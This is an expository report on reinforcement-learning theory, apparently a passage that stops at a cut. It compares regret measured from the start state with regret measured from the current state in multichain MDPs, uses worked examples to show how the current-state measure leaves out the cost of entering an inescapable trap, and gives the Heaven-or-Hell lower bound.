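# Regret measured from the current state, and why it does not count the cost of entering a trap

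## Background: decision processes, long-run reward and states that cannot be left

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions and adjusting to the numerical rewards it receives. Regret is the usual measure of how much reward the agent loses while learning. It is the difference between the reward the agent collected and the reward that a better policy, or rule for choosing actions, would have collected in the same environment. Much of the field's theory consists of proofs that the regret of some algorithm grows slowly. Such a proof is easy to interpret when the agent can repair every mistake. When a mistake can be permanent, the size of the regret depends on which states the better policy starts from in the definition, and under some common definitions a permanent loss adds almost nothing to the regret.

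### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ the agent observes the current state $s_t$, chooses an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This report assumes that the sets of states and actions are finite.

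Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of a retailer whose software checks the stock every midnight and decides how much to reorder. The state is the stock on the shelves and the action is the size of the order. The next day's uncertain demand determines the transition probabilities, and the day's profit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, can serve as the reward.

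A policy $\pi$ chooses actions from the current state or from the whole history so far. For example, "when fewer than three items remain, order up to ten" needs only the current state. A learning algorithm is also a policy, but it needs the history because its order tonight depends on past sales.

### Discounted value and gain

An agent that runs forever can collect infinite total reward, so comparing policies takes some other summary. One is the discounted value, which weights later rewards less by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

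$$V_\gamma^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_1 = s\Big].$$

Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, gives two interpretations of $\gamma$. It can represent interest, which makes money now worth more than money later, or a process that ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. If $\gamma = 0.99$, a profit a hundred nights away is worth about 37 per cent of its face value under the first interpretation. Under the second, the shop has a one per cent chance each night of closing for good.

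The gain drops the weights and takes the long-run average reward per step:

$$g^\pi(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_1 = s\Big].$$

For the shop, the gain is the average nightly profit over an indefinitely long run, so a disastrous first month does not affect it. The optimal gain $g^*(s)$ is the highest gain that any policy achieves from $s$.

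The two measures are closely related. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, go back to an expansion by David Blackwell from 1962, in which the discounted value equals

$$V_\gamma^\pi(s) = \frac{g^\pi(s)}{1-\gamma} + h^\pi(s) + \text{a remainder that vanishes as } \gamma \to 1.$$

The term $h^\pi(s)$, the bias, is the extra reward the policy collects on its way to its long-run average. So as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted reward lost to a temporary setback stays roughly fixed, while the loss from a permanent drop in gain grows without limit.

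### Which states the agent can get back to

Under a fixed policy that uses only the current state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A set of states is closed if the chain never leaves it after entering. A recurrent class is a closed set in which the chain can get from every state to every other, so it keeps returning to all of them. Any state outside the recurrent classes is transient, meaning that the chain visits it only finitely many times. The gain of the policy depends only on the recurrent class in which the chain ends up. If, from some state, the chain has an 80 per cent chance of ending in a class that gives a reward of 1 per step and otherwise ends in a class that gives 0, the gain from that state is 0.8.

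Under a fixed policy, the agent eventually settles into some set of states. But the agent can change policy, and MDPs are classified by what is possible under at least one policy. For example, a robot in a two-room house receives a reward of 0.2 per step for staying in room A, 0.8 per step for staying in room B, and nothing for walking through the door between them.

- If the door opens from both sides, the MDP is communicating: the agent can reach every state from every other under some policy.
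- Suppose the robot arrives in a crate, from which it emerges into room A whatever it does, and to which it cannot return. The MDP is now weakly communicating. It has one closed set of mutually reachable states, plus a state that every policy leaves for good.
- If the door locks behind anyone who passes from B to A, the MDP is multichain and no longer weakly communicating. A robot in B can stay there or go to A, and from A there is no way back.

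With the ordinary door, the optimal gain is 0.8 from both rooms, because a robot in A can walk to B and stay there, and one step without reward does not affect the long-run average. The same argument works in any communicating MDP, because the trip from any state to the best region takes a finite time on average. It also works for the crate, since every policy leaves it. With the one-way door, the robot cannot get from A to B, so $g^*(B) = 0.8$ while $g^*(A) = 0.2$, and the optimal gain depends on the state.

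Dewanto and Gallagher warn that "multichain" has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, an MDP is multichain if at least one policy produces two or more recurrent classes. The house with the ordinary door is multichain in this sense because of the policy of always staying put. In the loose sense, every finite MDP is multichain, and *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) therefore lists weakly communicating MDPs as a subset of multichain ones. For permanent mistakes, the important distinction is between weakly communicating MDPs and all others.

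Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, say that essentially any real system in which some decisions are effectively irrevocable poses a multichain problem. Their examples are a machine that descends a slope too steep to climb again and one that takes a risky route and damages its parts. This seems right, with a small exception for choices that make no lasting difference. For example, if a robot can leave its crate by either of two flaps into the same room but cannot go back, its choice of flap is irrevocable, yet the MDP is weakly communicating.

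### Two nested equations for the optimal gain

In a multichain MDP an optimal policy has to do two jobs. It must steer towards the best region still within reach, and it must do well inside that region. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, describe these as a navigation problem and a recurrent problem, and each has its own equation. Yu and Heidt give the pair as follows, for every state $s$ with available actions $\mathcal{A}(s)$:

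$$g^*(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, g^*(s'),$$

$$h(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_*(s)} \Big\{ \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s') + r(s,a) \Big\} - g^*(s).$$

The upper equation, the gain equation, contains no immediate reward. It compares actions only by the average optimal gain of the states they lead to, and $\mathcal{A}_*(s)$ is the set of actions that attain the maximum. After any of these actions, the optimal gain is on average the same as before. The lower equation, the bias equation, compares only the actions in $\mathcal{A}_*(s)$, using immediate rewards and relative values $h$. When $g^*$ is the same in every state, every action attains the maximum in the gain equation, so only the bias equation distinguishes between actions.

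One of Yu and Heidt's examples, slightly simplified, has a loop of three states, $s_1 \to s_2 \to s_3 \to s_1$. The step from $s_1$ to $s_2$ gives a reward of 0 and the other two steps give 1, so staying in the loop has a gain of 2/3. From $s_1$ the agent can also move to a state $z$, which it can never leave and which gives a reward of 1 per step. Exiting to $z$ is optimal, so $g^* = 1$ in all four states. An MDP can therefore have a constant optimal gain without being weakly communicating.

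Now suppose the reward in $z$ is only 1/3 per step, and the exit move itself has reward 1. At $s_1$, exiting gives a higher immediate reward than moving to $s_2$, 1 against 0. But exiting lowers the optimal gain from 2/3 to 1/3, while moving to $s_2$ keeps it at 2/3, so the gain equation removes the exit from $\mathcal{A}_*(s_1)$. The bias equation then has the solution $h(s_1) = 0$, $h(s_2) = 2/3$, $h(s_3) = 1/3$, with $h(z)$ free because no remaining action connects the loop with $z$. The reward for exiting does not enter the calculation, however large it is.

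A policy can preserve the optimal gain at every step and still fail to achieve it, which is why the bias equation is also needed. Suppose the door between the two rooms of the house is open from both sides, staying in either room gives a reward of 1, and walking through the door gives 0. Every action preserves the optimal gain of 1, but a robot that walks back and forth forever gets no reward. *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* contains a small multichain example in which three policies each have an average reward of 1, but a fourth, which combines actions from them, has an average reward of 0.

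Yu and Heidt solve the pair with a decomposition due to John Bather. It first finds the closed communicating classes of the whole MDP, then the classes that would be closed if the agent never took an exit, and so on upwards until it has sorted every state. It then treats each class as a single point where the agent either stops and receives the best gain available inside the class, or exits. In the altered example, the lowest level is $z$, with a stopping reward of 1/3. The loop is above it, with a stopping reward of 2/3, so the agent should stay in the loop.

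### Traps

A trap is a state or region that the agent cannot leave and whose optimal gain is lower than the gain available before the agent entered it. In the altered example, $z$ is a trap, and so is room A behind the one-way door. A trap can be a single state where the only action is to do nothing, as in some of Puterman and Chan's models, or a large region with many states, many choices and a decent reward.

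Both parts of the definition are necessary. Dai compares two irreversible changes, breaking a glass when you have only glue to repair it and stirring cream into coffee, which people do on purpose. Dai therefore defines a recoverable MDP by its rewards rather than its transitions, as one in which the optimal gain is the same in every state. This condition is stricter than the absence of traps. For example, two sealed rooms with different long-run rewards fail it, even though nobody can move between them.

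Suppose the loop also has a shortcut at $s_1$ that pays 1, where the ordinary step pays 0. The shortcut leads to $s_2$ with probability 0.99 and to the trap $z$ with probability 0.01. Using it once lowers the expected optimal gain, initially 2/3, by 1/300. Zurek and Chen call such actions "gain-dropping" and observe that they can occur only at the edge of a connected region, where the agent may move to a state from which no policy is certain to return. If return were certain, the two states would have the same optimal gain. An agent that takes the shortcut on every lap uses it 100 times on average before it enters the trap. A hundred losses of 1/300 add up to 1/3, the difference between the optimal gains of the loop and the trap. Until it enters the trap, this agent earns 1 per step, while an agent that never takes the shortcut averages 2/3. It is about 100 ahead after some 300 steps, and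 loses that lead after roughly another 300 steps in the trap.

Under discounting, whether the shortcut is worth taking depends on $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted value from $s_1$ is about 83 for always taking the shortcut and about 66 for always circling safely. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the values are about 486 and 666, so circling safely is better. An agent that discounts heavily enough therefore does better by its own criterion with a policy that eventually enters the trap, which is a reason to define traps by gain.

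*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies learning with outside advice and defines safe actions through discounted value. It multiplies the optimal discounted value by $1-\gamma$, lets $\gamma$ tend to 1, and counts an action as avoiding traps if it attains the maximum of this limit. In a finite MDP the limit is the optimal gain, so the trap-avoiding actions are the members of $\mathcal{A}_*(s)$.

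### Regret as a comparison

Writing down these equations requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have at the start. Yu and Heidt's algorithms work without them, but require knowledge of which states can follow which. They may also need data from several runs, since a single run through a multichain MDP can miss relevant states. An agent with only one run and no such knowledge has to learn which actions lower the gain by trying them, and it may already be in a trap when it finds out.

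Regret compares such an agent with a benchmark, which is a policy together with the states in which it acts. In a communicating MDP the choice of states makes little difference because the optimal gain is the same from all of them, and Dai notes that the usual benchmark relies on this. With a trap, the optimal gain can depend on the state. After the robot falls into $z$, the best policy run from $s_1$ still earns 2/3 per step, but the best policy started in $z$ earns 1/3, the same as the robot.

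## Regret from the start and regret from the current state

Regret can be measured against a benchmark that starts from the agent's first state or from each state the agent reaches. These choices give different formulas, and after a permanent mistake the two regret values can differ by nearly all the available reward.

### The two formulas

Suppose an agent acts for $T$ steps, and the reward $r_t$ at each step is random, between 0 and 1, with mean $r(s_t, a_t)$. The agent's start-state regret is

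$$R_{\text{start}}(T) = T\,g^*(s_1) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The first term is the total reward an agent would collect if it earned the optimal gain of the first state on every step. Boone (2025) defines expected regret this way in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*.

The product $T g^*(s_1)$ only approximates the reward of the best policy, because that policy may take time to reach its long-run average. For example, the robot that walks from room A to room B through the ordinary door earns $0.8(T-1)$, which is 0.8 less than $T g^*$ however long the run. Boone shows that in any communicating MDP the error is at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of the optimal bias, which does not depend on $T$. The approximation therefore does not affect how fast regret grows.

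Current-state regret places the benchmark in whatever state the agent occupies at each step:

$$R_{\text{current}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(g^*(s_t) - r_t\big)\Big].$$

The two definitions of regret differ only in whether they use $g^*(s_1)$ or $g^*(s_t)$. In a communicating MDP these are the same number, and many papers write the benchmark as $T$ times an optimal gain without specifying a state. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) do this in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, after assuming that the agent can travel between any two states in a finite average time. In a multichain MDP the benchmark must specify a state, and $s_1$ and $s_t$ both seem natural choices.

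Boone's derivation shows how easily current-state regret arises. The expected reward at each step equals

$$g^*(s_t) + b^*(s_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[b^*(s_{t+1})\big] - \Delta^*(s_t, a_t),$$

where $b^*$ is the optimal bias and $\Delta^*$, the Bellman gap, is the long-run cost of choosing $a_t$ instead of an optimal action. Over many steps the bias terms cancel, apart from the first and the last, and a sum of $g^*(s_t)$ remains. Boone can write this sum as $T g^*(s_1)$ because the MDP is communicating. Without that assumption, the Bellman gaps add up to current-state regret, give or take a bounded error.

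Jaksch and colleagues say that they compare the learner with an optimal policy along that policy's own trajectory, whereas Strehl and Littman, who worked with discounted rewards, compared them along the learner's trajectory.

### An exit that pays once

A small environment shows how the two measures differ. The agent starts in a state $A$ with three actions. The first two keep it in $A$ and give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.8 respectively, and 0 otherwise. The third always gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a state $z$, which it cannot leave and where every later reward is 0. The optimal gains are $g^*(A) = 0.9$ and $g^*(z) = 0$, so $z$ is a trap. Let $T = 10{,}000$.

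An agent that immediately takes the third action collects a total reward of 1. The start-state benchmark is $10{,}000 \times 0.9 = 9{,}000$, so its start-state regret is 8,999.

At the first step the agent is in $A$, where the benchmark is 0.9 and the reward is 1, so this step contributes $-0.1$ to current-state regret. On each of the remaining 9,999 steps the agent is in $z$, where the benchmark and the reward are both 0, and these steps contribute nothing. The agent's total current-state regret is $-0.1$.

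Now consider a learner that knows to avoid the third action but not which of the other two is better. How it could know even this much is a separate problem. What remains is a two-armed bandit, the standard model of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown average rewards. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any algorithm that performs well in every such problem must, in the long run, have a regret of at least about

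$$\frac{0.9 - 0.8}{\mathrm{kl}(0.8,\, 0.9)}\,\ln T, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(p,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The quantity $\mathrm{kl}(0.8, 0.9)$, about 0.044, is the average evidence that one trial of the second action provides against the possibility that its mean is 0.9. The learner needs about $\ln T$ units of this evidence, or 9.2 here, which takes about 207 trials. Each trial lowers expected reward by 0.1, so the regret is about 21.

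Some algorithms attain this bound for rewards of 0 or 1 as $T$ grows, including the one in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (2011). At a finite $T$, the formula can be misleading if the two actions are hard to tell apart. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) gives a condition for a related algorithm, UCB1: the gap between the means, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, should be much larger than $\sqrt{K \ln T / T}$, where $K$ is the number of actions. Here the ratio is at least 0.25 and the square root is about 0.04, so the figure of 21 should have the right order of magnitude, which is enough for the comparison.

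The learner never leaves $A$, so the benchmark is 0.9 at every step under both formulas. Its regret is about 21 by either formula, and it earns about 8,979.

### The lost gain

The difference between the two measures is the lost gain,

$$L(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(g^*(s_1) - g^*(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

To see this, write $T g^*(s_1)$ as a sum of $T$ equal terms, then add and subtract $g^*(s_t)$ in each:

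$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{start}}(T) &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(g^*(s_1) - r_t\big)\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(g^*(s_1) - g^*(s_t)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(g^*(s_t) - r_t\big)\Big] \\
&= L(T) + R_{\text{current}}(T).
\end{aligned}
$$

This holds for every agent and every finite MDP. For the agent that goes straight to $z$, the lost gain is 0 at the first step and 0.9 at each of the other 9,999 steps, for a total of 8,999.1. Adding the current-state regret of $-0.1$ gives 8,999, as before.

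The expected lost gain per step never falls. Suppose the agent is in state $s_t$ and chooses $a_t$. By the gain equation, the average optimal gain of the next state is at most the optimal gain of the current one:

$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_t, a_t)\, g^*(s') \;\le\; \max_{a} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_t, a)\, g^*(s') \;=\; g^*(s_t).$$

Averaging over all possible histories up to step $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[g^*(s_{t+1})] \le \mathbb{E}[g^*(s_t)]$. Since $g^*(s_1)$ is fixed, the expected difference $g^*(s_1) - g^*(s_t)$ never decreases as $t$ grows. This also holds for agents that use their whole history, because the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

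The same inequality shows how much each choice contributes. Let $d(s,a)$ be the drop in average optimal gain when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$d(s,a) = g^*(s) - \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, g^*(s') \ge 0.$$

The expected lost gain at step $t$ is the sum of the expected drops at all earlier steps. Summing over $t$ gives

$$L(T) = \sum_{u=1}^{T} (T-u)\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(s_u,a_u)\big].$$

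A drop at step $u$ therefore counts once for each of the $T-u$ steps that follow. In the example, the third action causes a drop of 0.9 at step 1, which contributes $9{,}999 \times 0.9 = 8{,}999.1$ in total. In current-state regret, the drop does not count at any later step.

For an agent whose rule does not depend on $T$, the lost gain is therefore either zero forever or eventually proportional to $T$. If the agent has a one per cent chance of taking the third action at some step, its lost gain grows by at least 0.009 per step from then on. An agent designed for a known horizon can avoid this linear growth by making its chance of entering the trap smaller for longer horizons.

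*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also separates losses due to states from losses due to actions, but divides them differently.

The lost gain can fall in a single run, even though its expectation never does. Suppose every action in the first state leads with equal probability to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever or to a room that gives a reward of 0 forever. The optimal gain of the first state is 0.5. An agent that reaches the good room has a lost gain of $-0.5$ per step, and one that reaches the bad room has a lost gain of 0.5 per step. The average lost gain is zero because the agent's choice of action makes no difference.

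This example also gives a reason to prefer the current state as the benchmark. Many theorems bound regret with high probability in a single run, as well as on average. In the two-room environment, $T g^*(s_1) - \sum r_t$ is close to $T/2$ in half of all runs, even for an optimal policy. Regret measured from the current state does not count this loss from bad luck. But it also does not count a fall in gain that the agent chose, since $g^*(s_t)$ does not depend on how the agent reached $s_t$.

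### How the agents rank

The next table compares five ways of acting in the environment with $A$ and $z$, for $T = 10{,}000$.

| Behaviour | Expected reward | Current-state regret | Lost gain | Start-state regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always take the first action | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn which of the first two actions is better | about 8,979 | about 21 | 0 | about 21 |
| Always take the second action | 8,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
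| Take the first action 5,000 times, then the third | 4,501 | −0.1 | 4,499.1 | 4,499 |
| Take the third action at once | 1 | −0.1 | 8,999.1 | 8,999 |

Start-state regret ranks the rows by expected reward, because it is a constant minus that reward. By current-state regret, the agent that earns 1 does better than the learner that earns nearly 9,000. It also does better than an agent that knows all the probabilities and takes the first action every time.

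The lowest current-state regret any policy can have in this environment is $-0.1$. Each use of the first action adds 0 on average, each use of the second adds 0.1, and the third subtracts 0.1 but is available only once. Any policy that uses the first action until it takes the third therefore has this minimum regret, no matter when it leaves. The regret is the same for leaving at step 1 and at step 5,001, although the rewards differ by 4,500.

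Leaving at step 10,000 also gives $-0.1$, and here the score is reasonable. No steps remain in which the agent could lose reward, so it earns 9,000.1, slightly more than the benchmark, and its start-state regret is $-0.1$ as well.

The two measures disagree more as the horizon grows. At $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, the agent that takes the third action at once has a start-state regret of 899,999, but its current-state regret is still $-0.1$. The learner's regret rises only to about 31 by the Lai–Robbins formula. The trapped agent therefore still has the better current-state regret, even though it falls further behind the learner in reward.

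Current-state regret leaves out the cost of entering $z$ even when the agent can still make mistakes there. Suppose that $z$ instead offers two actions that pay 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. An agent that enters at once and then learns which is better has a current-state regret of about 25 by the same formula, close to the safe learner's 21. But it earns only about 1,976, compared with the safe learner's 8,979. Current-state regret measures how well each agent learned in the state it was in, and the scores are similar because the two learning problems are about equally hard.

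### What "zero regret" after a trap means

Plaut and colleagues describe this kind of comparison as "defining regret relative to prior errors". An agent that has made a catastrophic error counts as successful if it then does as well as possible, which happens automatically in a place where all actions are equivalent. It is roughly right to say that a trapped agent has zero regret, but the exact statement depends on which steps one counts and which benchmark one uses.

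After the agent enters $z$, current-state regret is zero on every step, because the best possible reward and the actual reward are both 0. In a trap where the agent's choices still affect its reward, it can have regret, but only for suboptimal choices made inside the trap.

The step that enters the trap can have nonzero regret, but it adds at most 1, because $g^*(s_t)$ and $r_t$ both lie between 0 and 1. Plaut and colleagues make the same estimate for regret relative to a reference policy. A catastrophic error adds at most about 1, because regret at every later step is calculated with the error already made. Their simplest version compares the reward of the agent's action with that of the reference policy's action in the same state. If the reference policy always takes the first action in $A$, the agent that goes straight to $z$ again has regret $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$.

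An agent may take several irreversible steps, for example moving from a region with gain 0.9 to one with 0.5 and then to one with 0. Each such step adds at most 1 to current-state regret, and the expected number of steps that lower the gain has a limit that does not depend on $T$. Zurek and Chen call the largest such expected number, over all policies and starting states, the gain-dropping time, and prove that it is finite in every finite MDP. It is at most $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest positive value of $d(s,a)$, because each expected drop is at least $\delta$ and together they add up to at most $g^*(s_1)$, which is at most 1. In the environment with $A$ and $z$, the only positive drop is 0.9, and this drop can happen only once. Over any horizon, the steps that lower the gain therefore add at most a constant to current-state regret, while the reward lost because of the lower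 gain grows in proportion to $T$.

One could go further and use the gain of the region where the agent ends up as the benchmark for the whole run. This is well defined because, as Yu and Heidt prove, all states in one of their communicating classes have the same optimal gain. With this benchmark, entering a trap adds no regret. For the agent that goes straight to $z$, the benchmark is $T \times 0 = 0$. Its regret would be 0 if entry gave no reward, and it is $-1$ when entry gives a reward of 1. Its long-run average regret is 0 in both cases, because the agent's average reward and the optimal gain of its final region are both 0.

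This hindsight benchmark also makes the agent's earlier rewards look like outperformance. The agent that takes the first action 5,000 times before leaving has a regret of $-4{,}501$ by this measure, because every reward it received in $A$ counts as a gain over a benchmark of 0. Current-state regret avoids this distortion by comparing the agent's rewards with 0.9 per step for as long as it stays in $A$.

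### When entering is cheap and when it scores best

The third action pays 1 in the original example, more than the 0.9 that the agent can expect by staying. If it pays $e$ instead, an agent that takes it at once has

$$R_{\text{current}} = 0.9 - e, \qquad R_{\text{start}} = 9{,}000 - e.$$

When $e$ is greater than 0.9, entering the trap gives a negative current-state regret, lower than that of any policy that stays in $A$. At $e = 0.9$, it ties with always taking the first action. Below 0.9, entering counts as a mistake, but a small one. It adds 0.4 to the regret at $e = 0.5$ and 0.9 at $e = 0$, the same as using the second action nine times. A learner normally has to try the second action far more than nine times to find out that it is worse. So even at $e = 0$, the trapped agent has a lower current-state regret than the learner, though not lower than the fully informed policy.

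The formula for $R_{\text{current}}$ does not include the trap's gain. If $z$ gave a reward of 0.85 per step instead of 0, the lost gain from entering at once with $e = 1$ would be about 500 instead of 8,999.1. The current-state regret would be $-0.1$ in both cases, so it does not distinguish a region with slightly lower reward from one with no reward.

A certain exit gives its entry reward only once, which limits how much an agent can improve its score by leaving, but a risky action can give its reward many times before the agent enters the trap. The three-state loop described earlier, with an optimal gain of 2/3, had a shortcut that gave a reward of 1 and led to a trap with probability 0.01. An agent that always takes the shortcut stays in the loop for 298 steps on average. It earns 1 on each of those steps, which adds $-1/3$ per step to its current-state regret. In the trap it earns the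 best reward available, 1/3 per step, so its current-state regret stops changing at about $-99$. Over 10,000 steps this agent earns about 3,532, while one that circles safely earns 6,666. Its start-state regret is about 3,135. If the trap probability were 0.001, current-state regret would level off at about $-999$.

Current-state regret does have a lower limit in each finite MDP, and a result that Zurek and Chen use makes it possible to calculate one. If one adds a large enough multiple of the optimal gain to a suitable bias, the resulting function $H$ satisfies, for every state and every action,

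$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,H(s') \;\le\; g^*(s) + H(s).$$

The current-state regret at each step is therefore at least the expected increase in $H$. Summing over the run leaves only the first and last values:

$$R_{\text{current}}(T) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[H(s_{T+1})\big] - H(s_1).$$

In the original example, $H(A) = 0.1$ and $H(z) = 0$ satisfy the condition, so current-state regret cannot fall below $-0.1$. For the loop with the shortcut, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about $-99$. The bound is constant for each environment, but it can be far below zero when a risky action gives a high reward and rarely leads to the trap.

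Because current-state regret has this lower limit, it cannot offset a lost gain that grows in proportion to $T$. An agent whose rule does not depend on $T$ can therefore have sublinear start-state regret in a given finite MDP only if it has zero probability of ever lowering the optimal gain. It can have sublinear current-state regret without meeting this condition.

### Reachable from where?

Authors sometimes describe a benchmark as the best policy among the reachable states, or as the best that the agent can still reach. "Reachable" can mean reachable from the agent's first state or from its current one. In the example, the set of states reachable from the first state, $s_1$, includes both $A$ and $z$, and it doesn't change when the agent moves to $z$. A benchmark based on that set therefore stays at 0.9 per step, and regret still includes the reward lost by entering the trap. Once the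 agent has entered, only $z$ is reachable from its current state, so a benchmark based on the current state falls to 0, as does the agent's reward.

Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, measure reachability from the first state. They address descriptions of an environment that include impossible states. In the video game Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. An image of a wall with a hole in its middle can be drawn, but play that starts from an intact wall can never produce it. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, some combinations of position and speed are physically impossible. It makes sense to leave such states out of the benchmark because no policy could visit them from the start.

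For a multichain MDP, Fruit and colleagues compare the agent with $g^*(s_1)$ and assume that every state some policy can reach from $s_1$ with positive probability has a way back to $s_1$. These reachable states form a communicating set, so the optimal gain is the same throughout it and the agent cannot enter a trap. Their result covers environments with different gains in different regions, provided that the agent cannot move from its own region to a worse one. The assumption fails if the agent starts in $A$, because it can reach $z$ but cannot return, and holds if the agent starts in $z$, where the benchmark is 0.

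Unreachable states can cause a different kind of linear regret. Fruit and colleagues explain that many earlier algorithms assume unvisited states are highly rewarding, so they keep trying to reach them even when no policy can. If the agent can always return from these attempts, the optimal gain never changes, so the lost gain is zero and current-state regret equals start-state regret. Both grow linearly. Current-state regret therefore counts endless wasted effort, as long as the agent could still do better from its current state.

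Reachability with positive probability is also a weaker condition than reachability with certainty. In the environment with two equally likely rooms, the room with reward 1 is reachable from the first state, but the optimal gain from that state is 0.5. If the benchmark were 1, the gain of the best reachable region, regret would include the effect of a random outcome that the agent cannot control. Start-state regret uses $g^*(s_1)$, which averages over such outcomes.

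If someone else places an agent in $z$, its regret is zero under both formulas, which is correct because it never had a better option. If an agent walks into $z$ from $A$, its current-state regret is also zero on every step it spends in $z$, and only its start-state regret reflects that it could have stayed in $A$.

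## Why no algorithm can keep regret from the start small in every environment

Start-state regret counts everything an agent loses by entering a trap, so a guarantee that it stays small in every environment would be very valuable. Two very small MDPs are enough to prove that no algorithm can have this guarantee. In both, every agent has tiny current-state regret.

### Two doors

At the first step, an agent chooses between two doors and gets a reward of 0 either way. One door leads to Heaven, where every action gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to Hell, where every action gives 0. The agent can never leave either one. In the MDP $M_L$ the left door leads to Heaven, and in $M_R$ the right door does. The two MDPs are otherwise identical.

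Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Marcus Hutter used almost the same pair of environments, with rewards that begin at the first step, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and again in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

Take any algorithm, and let $p$ be the probability that it chooses the left door. This probability is the same in both MDPs, because the agent has the same first state in front of it and no history to learn from. The best policy earns $T-1$ in either MDP. The agent earns $p(T-1)$ on average in $M_L$ and $(1-p)(T-1)$ in $M_R$, so its shortfalls are

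$$(1-p)(T-1) \ \text{ in } M_L, \qquad p\,(T-1) \ \text{ in } M_R.$$

The two shortfalls add up to $T-1$ whatever $p$ is, so at least one is $(T-1)/2$ or more. Start-state regret is larger than the shortfall by 1, because its benchmark $T g^*(s_1) = T$ includes a first-step reward that no policy can earn. For $T = 10{,}000$, every algorithm has a start-state regret of at least 5,000.5 in one of the two MDPs.

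The proof allows the algorithm unlimited computing power and memory. The algorithm may also be given $T$ and complete descriptions of $M_L$ and $M_R$, as long as it isn't told which of them it is in. The first step reveals which one it is, but by then the information is no longer useful.

Hutter's version considers agents that choose a door deterministically, and each of them gets a total reward of 0 in one of the MDPs. An agent that flips a coin halves this worst-case loss, and the calculation above shows that no agent can do better. The worst-case loss is larger with more doors. If only one of $K$ doors leads to Heaven, there are $K$ possible environments, and the agent's chances of choosing correctly in them add up to 1. Its chance is therefore at most $1/K$ in some environment, so with ten doors it loses at least 90 per cent of the available reward there.

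Current-state regret is 1 in both MDPs for every agent. At the first step, the benchmark is $g^*(s_1) = 1$ and the reward is 0. After that, the benchmark and the reward are both 1 in Heaven and both 0 in Hell, so no more regret is added. Start-state regret is this 1 plus the lost gain, which is $T-1$ times the probability of choosing the door to Hell.

### Why the loss grows with the length of the run

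Ignorance alone does not make regret grow in proportion to $T$. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives another example, in which one of $N$ actions always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. An agent that tries them in turn makes at most $N-1$ errors, however long it runs. It starts out knowing even less than the agent at the doors, but its regret stays bounded because it can choose again after an error.

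Some mistakes fall between these cases because the agent can repair them, but only by losing a lot of reward. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) also uses two nearly identical MDPs, each with two states and two actions. In one of them, the learner has to visit the second state to have sublinear regret. A learner without prior knowledge that does well in that MDP must have regret of at least order $B$ in the other, where $B$ sets how much reward is lost by exploring. If $B$ is fixed, this is a one-off loss that matters less and less as the run continues, whereas the loss from a trap is proportional to the time that remains.

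Even repairable mistakes can make it impossible to guarantee small regret, if repairing them takes long enough. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, construct a family of environments with two actions, $a$ and $b$. In the simplest, $a$ always gives a reward of 1 and $b$ always gives 0. In the others, $b$ gives a reward of 2 once the agent has used $b$ more times in a row than it has used $a$ in total, provided that it has used $a$ at least $s$ times, where $s$ differs between environments.

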